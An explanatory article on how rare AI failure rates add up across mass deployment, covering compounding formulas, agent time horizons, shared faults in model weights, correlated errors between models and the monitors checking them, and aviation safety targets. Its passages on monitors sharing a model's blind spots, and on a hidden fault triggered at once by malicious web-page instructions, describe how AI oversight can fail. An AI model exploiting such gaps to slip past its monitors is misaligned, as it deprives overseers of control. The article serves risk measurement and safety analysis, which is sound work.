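# How rare AI failures add up across mass deployment, and whether safe failure rates can be measured

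## How a small failure rate becomes a likely event

Large language models generate text in answer to queries, and many now also run code, manage files and make purchases. Before releasing a model, developers test it on sample queries and count how often it does something harmful. Typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A behavior that occurs once in ten million queries will almost certainly be absent from the test results, but it will occur about 300 times a day in a service that handles 3 billion queries daily.

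Three billion messages a day is a realistic load. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* (United Nations University) reports about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) cites a later figure of 1.2 billion active users from an OpenAI product lead, so 3 billion messages a day is probably low by now.

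*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a single round of testing can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people out of their banking details, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer to each request, it complied with about 5 of the 313. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with about 232. For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from 1 to 56.

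Some of that rise could come from errors by the grader, which was another model that decided whether each answer counted as a failure. It judged 10,000 answers to each request, so if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests as failures even for a model that never failed. The models tested are also small, and most of the harmful answers were far from catastrophic, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But testing one answer per request cannot reveal a behavior that needs thousands of tries to appear.

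### What counts as a failure, and per what

A catastrophic failure is a model output or action that causes severe harm which nobody can undo. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own: deleting a company's production database, or executing an irreversible financial transaction. This definition is wider than that of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the threshold as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A single wrongful death would therefore meet only the wider definition.

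An exposure is one occasion on which a catastrophic failure could happen, such as a query, an agent's step or an hour of operation. The failure rate is the probability of such a failure per stated unit of use, so "one in a billion" is incomplete without a unit such as "per query" or "per hour".

### The compounding formula

Let p be the failure rate per query and N the number of queries. A single query passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, then all N of them pass with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The only alternative to that is at least one failure:

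P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p there is a form that is easier to work with. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, and when p is a millionth or less, everything after the first term hardly matters. So (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), which gives

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

At p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10⁶, the two forms agree to six decimal places. The second shows that the risk depends only on the product Np. If a developer makes a failure a thousand times rarer but the number of queries grows a thousandfold, the risk stays the same.

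In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli derive both forms for software such as flight controls, on the condition that p stays constant over time. That is a strong assumption for a model whose developer keeps updating it and whose users keep finding new ways to misuse it. Some queries are also far more dangerous than others, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). As long as each pᵢ is small, this is about 1 − e^(−sum of the pᵢ), so the simple formula still works with p as the average rate. Independence is harder to defend, since real queries are certainly dependent on one another to some degree.

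### Probability and expected number

The product Np is the expected number of failures, which is the average count over many repetitions of the same deployment. This is true whether or not the queries are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to turn a measured failure rate into incidents at a given query volume.

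The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues do this in a footnote. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, they approximate 1 − (1 − p)^N as Np, which is 1. Np is the expected number of failures per day. A probability of 1 would mean a failure every day, but the true probability is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. About 37% of days would have no failures, another 37% exactly one, 18% two, and 8% three or more. The average is still one per day because some days have several.

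When Np is well below 1, the expected number of failures is close to the probability of at least one failure, so one can stand in for the other (at Np = 0.01, the probability is 0.00995). Above 1, the expected number keeps growing in proportion to use, while the probability levels off just under 100%. Someone who wants to limit the total harm over a year needs the expected number, while someone who wants no failures at all needs the probability.

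The table gives the probability of at least one failure, with the expected number in brackets. At 3 billion queries a day, a million queries take about 29 seconds, a billion take 8 hours, and a trillion take 11 months.

| Failure rate per query (p) | N = 10⁶ queries | N = 10⁹ queries | N = 10¹² queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% (1) | nearly 100% (1,000) | nearly 100% (1,000,000) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% (0.001) | 63% (1) | nearly 100% (1,000) |
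| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 0.1% (0.001) | 63% (1) |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000001% (10⁻⁹) | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 0.1% (0.001) |

The probability of at least one failure rises from 1% to 99% when Np, the expected number of failures, grows by a factor of about 460. A developer who knows the failure rate only to within a factor of a thousand may therefore be unable to say whether a catastrophe in the coming year is very unlikely or almost certain.

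For the service with 3 billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means three expected failures a day, with a 95% chance of at least one on the first day and 99.8% by the end of the second. At one in a trillion, the service can expect about 1.1 failures a year, with a 67% chance of at least one in that year. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes large-scale use as making low-probability events "eventual certainties". That is right given enough queries, but the wait can be far longer than any model stays in use. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the first failure would take about 900 years on average.

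### The same rate in other units

The same failure rate can look excellent for one user and dreadful for a whole service. Someone who sends ten queries a day for fifty years sends about 180,000. If one query in a billion fails catastrophically, that person has roughly a 1 in 5,500 chance of ever setting off a failure. The service handles 125 million queries an hour, so at the same rate it produces 0.125 failures an hour, or one every eight hours on average.

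Butler and Finelli label software "low reliability" if it fails more than once in a thousand hours, and ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. The service, taken as a single system, fails more than a hundred times as often as the low-reliability limit. To count as ultrareliable, it would need a failure rate under 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their bands describe a single system, such as the computer on one aircraft, and a service with a billion users is more like a fleet. But their own conversion from hours to inputs gives numbers of similar size. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second, and must keep its chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹, can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs.

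### Why average performance is a poor guide

Developers mostly report a model's average performance, as the share of test questions it gets right. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate of 99.999%, which engineers call "five nines", means 10 failures per million uses, compared with 1,000 per million at 99.9%. At five nines, the service with 3 billion queries a day would still fail 30,000 times a day.

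Ordinary benchmarks barely detect such differences. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both achieved perfect scores on AIME 2025, a set of thirty competition math problems. A model with a 99% chance of solving each problem would have a 74% chance of a perfect score, even though it would fail a thousand times as often as a five-nines model. To look for the differences directly, Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers, and took a majority vote over repeated answers to each variant. On one problem, two models that were both above 99.9% accuracy failed at rates of 254 and 614 per million. The failures were also concentrated on a few inputs, which is one reason to be wary of treating queries as independent.

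How much these failures matter depends on the kind of mistake. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) sorts the errors of open models by severity and finds between about 3,000 and 63,000 severe ones per million queries, depending on the model. These errors, which the paper calls catastrophic, are badly wrong answers, and someone can repair the damage from most such answers. If everyday queries resembled the paper's test questions, even the best of these models would give about 9 million such answers a day in a service with 3 billion daily queries. That would be a serious product defect, and the harm would grow with use, but a developer could weigh it against the benefits and reduce it over time.

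### When one failure is too many

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behavior over long periods, longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. Mistakes accumulate in this setting, but the developer corrects them before they add up to much. By contrast, *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as something so harmful that people would refuse to accept it "even a single time". Because no number of good answers offsets a catastrophe, Christiano scores a learning algorithm separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on the reward it earns if there is none.

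Scale blurs this line somewhat. In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take effect. The stakes are low only if ρk is small compared with the total value at risk. A service that handles 3 billion queries a day and is updated monthly makes 90 billion decisions between updates. If each could do at most one cent's worth of harm, ρk would be $900 million. Christiano also grants that a world of small, slow decisions can still go badly wrong gradually if people do not understand what the AI is doing. Failures that accumulate therefore need watching too, but averages are no help at all with irreversible ones.

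To meet a standard of "not even a single time", a developer can aim for a failure rate so low that a failure remains unlikely over all the exposures there will ever be. The standard can't reasonably require a rate of exactly zero, because no finite number of tests could establish that. Yang and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that safety training may leave small failure probabilities. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly classes a failure as "extremely improbable" if no one anticipates it during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type.

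This leaves the questions of what failure rate is low enough and how anyone would know that a model had reached it. Answering one gives little help with the other. It is easy to set a target of 10⁻¹⁵ failures per query, but a test of a thousand queries can't show whether a model meets it. A model that meets the target will almost always complete the test without a failure, and a model that fails ten billion times as often will still do so 99% of the time.

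A developer who has to answer both questions first counts the exposures and asks how many are independent. They then set a limit on total harm, drawing on decades of practice in aviation and nuclear power in setting and defending such limits. From that limit they can derive a failure budget, the highest failure rate allowed, and divide it among causes. The developer then gathers evidence that the model stays within the budget, starting with ordinary testing and moving on to forecasts from the riskiest test queries and sampling methods for rates too small to observe. They must also check that the test inputs resemble real use, and keep measuring after release.

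## Count the exposures and ask how many are independent

Public figures give only a rough count of exposures. OpenAI has not updated its 2025 total of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. Weekly users have since grown to 1.2 billion, including 200 million added in two months of 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which cites the newsletter Big Technology.

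In mid-2025, weekly users sent an average of about 3.6 messages a day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send 4.3 billion messages a day. The rate may have risen or fallen since then. OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but an influx of new users lowers the average. The running example still uses a round and fairly conservative 3 billion queries a day, or about 1.1 × 10¹² a year.

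These figures count messages and people, not hours of agent work, and one message can start an agent that takes hundreds of steps. If 1% of the 3 billion daily queries each started a task of 200 steps, those 30 million tasks would contain 6 billion steps, twice the number of queries. If every step could fail catastrophically, a developer who counted only messages would miss about two-thirds of the exposures.

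### Choosing a unit and converting between units

To convert a failure rate to a larger unit, a developer needs to know how many exposures that unit contains. If a task has k queries or steps and each fails with probability q, the compounding formula gives a failure rate of about kq for the task, as long as kq is small. The table applies this rule to a service with 3 billion exposures a day, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The sizes of the larger units are assumed round numbers.

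| Unit | Exposures per unit | Failure rate per unit | Units per day | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query or agent step | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 |
| Conversation | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million | 3 |
| Agent task | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million | 3 |
| Agent-hour | 600 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million | 3 |

The last column has to stay the same, so it is a useful check. The common mistake is to carry a number over without its unit. For example, a developer who applies a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to each step allows 600 times the target failure rate.

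The conversion also assumes that risk grows in proportion to length, which isn't always true. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that safety-related failures of flight-control computers are most likely at takeoff and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. Similarly, if an agent reads files for an hour and then changes a live database once, most of the risk lies in that change. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, Littlewood and Strigini recommend using the probability of failure each time the system is called on. That measure also suits a monitor model whose only job is to stop another model when it misbehaves.

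### Why long tasks are harder

An agent works through a task in steps, such as reading a file or running a command. If each step fails with probability q, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, then a task of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − q)^k. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes 90% of 100-step tasks, but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

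The assumption that one bad step is enough to cause failure is often too pessimistic for ordinary errors, since an agent that breaks a program can notice the error message and repair the damage. It fits catastrophic failures better, because they are by definition beyond repair, but most of the data are on everyday mistakes.

Much of that data comes from METR, a research organization that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at 95%, let alone at the higher success rates that matter for catastrophes.

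Estimating the horizon at those levels requires assuming a curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same however far it has come. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The reasoning is the same as for steps, but nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because a one-hour task can be treated as six ten-minute tasks or sixty one-minute tasks with the same result.

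The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate p, through the formula

T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes at 80% success, while METR estimated 15. It predicts 51 seconds at 99% and 5 seconds at 99.9%. METR had found that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. At that rate, Ord calculated, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

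People did not fit the curve as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may be better at correcting their own mistakes. The human data also mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

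S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

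For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes short tasks less reliable, because more of the risk comes at the start. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard. If the 50% horizon is 59 minutes, the 99% horizon is three seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's two public data sets contain 170 and 228 tasks.

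Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted can't establish a falling hazard, however precisely anyone measures them, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. Its hazard never changes within any task, but the curve flattens as if the agent became safer with time, because it already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes, leaving only the easy ones to fail as tasks get longer. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

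Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. The single two-hour run succeeds more often than the pair if the hazard falls during a task, and less often if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. When Zhao used only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a glitch, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data set and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer one.

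That isn't strong evidence that agents get more dangerous as they go. In the newer data, the effect disappears for every leading model when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people and excludes those with estimated times. The test also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, but long tasks may be harder minute for minute. The half-life model is still a reasonable default, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

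The uncertainty matters most to a developer who tests an agent on short tasks and then deploys it on long ones. Suppose one-hour tasks have a small, known rate of catastrophic failure. Under a constant hazard, the rate for 100-hour tasks is 100 times higher. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it is only 16 times higher, and with 1.5, which is close to Zhao's median estimate for the newer data, it is 1,000 times higher. METR's tasks mostly measure whether an agent finishes the job, and catastrophic failures may not follow the same curve.

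### A million agents

An agent that runs around the clock with a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would fail about once in 114,000 years. A million such agents would run for a total of 8.76 × 10⁹ hours a year and would have on average about nine catastrophic failures in that time. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 6,400.

The same rate carries much less risk in aviation, where it is a familiar requirement for critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that 10⁻⁹ failures per hour gives about a 10% chance of any failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million hours of operation, and the million agents run for 88 times as many hours in a single year. To reduce the chance of any failure among them to 10% a year, each agent would need a failure rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

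A large fleet also exposes faults that no single user would meet. Littlewood and Strigini describe data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running time. A million agents running for a year accumulate a million years of running time, so they would run into each such fault about 200 times.

Time horizons are measured in human working hours, while the fleet's 8.76 × 10⁹ hours are clock hours. If the agents work ten times as fast as people, they do 8.76 × 10¹⁰ human-hours of work in a year. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per human-hour would then produce about 88 failures rather than nine.

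### One fault in every copy

So far, each hour or query has counted as a separate draw. But a million agents that run on the same model all use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the weights contain a fault, every agent has it. Engineers call failures that share a source common-cause failures, and their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

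Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden fault that causes a catastrophic failure once in 10 million queries. Without the fault, it never fails. Its average failure rate is 1% of 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹. A developer who puts that average into the compounding formula for 10¹² queries, about 11 months of use, will conclude that a failure is practically certain, when the true probability is 1%.

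| Over 10¹² queries | Independent failures | Possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Expected number of failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | nearly 100% | 1% |
| Failures, if there are any | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

The shared fault makes a disaster a hundred times less likely and a hundred times larger, so the expected number of incidents is the same in both cases and can't be used to choose between them. Someone who wants no failures at all should prefer the shared fault, because it gives a 99% chance of none. A government or an insurer that could cope with a thousand incidents but not a hundred thousand should prefer independent failures.

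The size of the disaster depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. At 3 billion queries a day, it would cause 300 failures a day, with the first coming after about five minutes on average. If the failures are obvious and the developer withdraws the model within a day, there will be about 300 failures rather than 100,000. Shared weights help here because one correction repairs every copy.

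They are no advantage if the damage stays hidden for months, or if something triggers the fault everywhere at once, such as a date, malicious instructions on a popular web page, or an update to a program that all the agents use. In the fleet of a million agents, an average of 8.76 failures a year could mean about nine separate accidents in a typical year, or a 1 in 114,000 chance each year that all million agents fail together. The failure rate per agent-hour is the same in both cases.

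All queries to a model use the same weights, so when the risk is a hidden fault in those weights, a trillion queries are closer to one independent draw than to a trillion. New draws come from changes to the model. If a developer releases 20 versions in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of such a fault, the chance that at least one version has it is about 18%. Successive versions share much of their training data and methods, so the true figure would probably be between 1% and 18%.

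A real model probably has both scattered, unrelated failures and some chance of a serious shared fault. The developer therefore needs to count exposures for the scattered failures and separately made models or versions for the shared faults.

### Why a second model doesn't multiply safety

One defense against a fault in a model is to have another model check its work. The rate of undetected failures is then the first model's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's chance of missing that model's failures. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 queries, and a monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous outputs in general. If the monitor missed this model's dangerous outputs at the same rate, one query in a million would lead to an undetected failure. If it misses 10% of them, the rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

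Some inputs are harder than others, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that this alone makes systems fail together, even if different teams built them with no contact. If one system fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail on it too.

In symbols, let h be the probability that a separately built system fails on a given input. Two such systems both fail on that input with probability h². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

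average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

The first term on the right is the rate we would get by multiplying the two systems' failure rates. The variance is what uneven difficulty adds to that rate, and it is never negative. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each system fails on 10% of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each system then has a failure rate of one in 1,000, but they fail together on one input in 10,000 rather than the one in a million that multiplication predicts.

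The classic test of independence used ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

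Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to detect when three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot that this happens when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0.

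Knight and Leveson cautioned that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, though less so than the theory predicted, and that their result might not extend to other programs. Their result has held up well with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. These versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

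Voting still helped. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three, and the worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one version but left most of the shared ones. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per million.

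A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority votes achieved only about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all solutions came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. So running one model several times and comparing the answers is a weak substitute for using different models.

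### How alike are the errors of different models?

Using different companies' models doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

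The study also found that models used as graders tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A monitor with the same blind spot as the model it watches would make the same kind of mistake and miss the failures the developer needs it to catch.

Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

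effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the effective number is 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or 1.8. The researchers also made ten judges from five smaller open models by giving each model two styles of prompt. With a correlation of 0.21, these ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found about two independent votes in a panel of nine. The effective number describes how much evidence the votes contain but doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right. On a set of safety-related comparisons, though, the three leading models were right 71% of the time individually and only 68% by majority vote.

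Weaker models can help because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone.

A majority vote may be the wrong rule for catastrophic failures. A developer could instead block an action if any one monitor objects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that a rule requiring only one objection would catch most errors, but would also raise many false alarms.

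All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, or about one question in 60. If 15 models each erred independently half the time, they would all be wrong on only one question in 33,000. Some of the shared errors could be faults in the answer key, but a developer would be unwise to count on that.

These studies measure common errors on tests and programming problems, so their correlations may not carry over to rare catastrophes. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers have to estimate the degree of dependence separately for each system. Measuring it directly is hardly possible at very low failure rates, because checking whether two models fail together no more than once in a billion queries would take billions of queries.

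A developer can make a more modest measurement by collecting cases in which the main model has failed, including failures that testers provoked, and counting how many the monitor misses. If it misses 100 out of 1,000, the developer can claim that the monitor makes failures about ten times rarer, as long as failures in real use resemble those in the collection.

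## See how aviation and nuclear power set and defend their budgets

A developer who has counted the exposures still needs a target failure rate. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such targets for decades. They started with the total harm they would tolerate and divided it among causes. They also learned not to trust a calculated probability on its own.

### Where one in a billion flight hours comes from

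In aviation, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The number goes back to Concorde, according to an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which tells manufacturers how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused roughly 10% of them. It therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

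Adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft, to compare them with that total, proved impractical. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and it gave each an equal share. A failure condition is a dangerous state with one or more failures or errors behind it, such as the loss of every display that shows the pilots their altitude. The derivation fits on one line:

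10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 10% from systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The FAA adopted this figure in 1982 and has kept it. All the inputs were round estimates, and the last was little more than a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would average one severe accident every million hours from its systems alone, the same rate that 1960s aircraft had from all causes. The FAA defends keeping the figure by citing the safety record of the aircraft built under it, and adds that the figure isn't a goal for the accident rate.

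Littlewood and Strigini cite a 10% chance of a failure for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, or about 10⁸ flight hours. That figure covers only one failure condition at the limit. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the same fleet would average ten catastrophic failures over that period.

In a fleet ten times as large, each failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once, so that rate would no longer count as "extremely improbable" in the FAA's sense.

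### Stricter limits for worse outcomes

The FAA sorts failure conditions by severity and makes the limit a hundred times stricter with each step up. The last column of the table applies each limit to the fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Expected number in 10⁸ hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | 100,000 |
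| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

These limits are approximate. Because data on how often parts fail are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit in the two worst classes.

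Each rate is an average over the whole fleet. It equals the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, manufacturers calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide it by the length of that flight in hours.

Averaging over a whole flight could hide a risk that exists only during one part of it. Suppose a failure condition can occur only at landing, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the rate would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the design would pass. The FAA instead requires the manufacturer to divide by one hour however long the flight is, so the rate stays at 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the design fails. The same rule would suit an AI agent whose risk lies mostly in one irreversible change.

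### How a manufacturer argues that it meets the limit

Nobody can fly a new aircraft for billions of hours before selling it, so the manufacturer calculates the rate of catastrophic failure from the failure rates of its parts. Many parts have long service records that show how often they fail. Engineers then draw a fault tree, starting from the catastrophic outcome and working down to every combination of part failures that would cause it.

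The FAA gives an example with seven combinations of failures on a 2.5-hour flight. In one combination, a part fails during the flight after a second part, such as its backup, has already failed unnoticed. The first part fails once in 10 million hours, so it has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing on this flight. The second fails once in 250,000 hours, but up to 1,000 hours can pass before anyone checks it, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two chances gives 10⁻⁹ per flight. The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

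That total is within the limit, but the design still doesn't meet the FAA's rules. When two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden, the FAA wants the hidden one to have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, however reliable the other part is. The second part's hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000, so someone would have to check the part every 250 hours. The FAA also limits the remaining risk once the hidden failure has happened, and two of the other combinations exceed that limit. These rules protect against a combined probability that looks small only because one of the probabilities multiplied to get it is wrong.

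No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is, and this rule comes before any of this arithmetic. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

A manufacturer could meet this rule on paper by installing two copies of a part, even if one event could disable both. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. *System Design Analysis* (1982), the FAA's original version of this guidance, reports that the problem the agency saw most often in manufacturers' calculations was the mishandling of events that were not independent. Manufacturers now have to look for shared causes in a separate analysis, checking, for example, whether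 a burst tire or leaking fluid could disable both a system and its backup, and whether one design or maintenance error could affect both.

### Software gets no failure rate

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. But software fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design, and the same input will cause the same failure every time. In 1982, the FAA wrote that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate the probability of such mistakes. It instead told manufacturers to follow DO-178, an industry standard for developing aircraft software, and it still accepts that approach.

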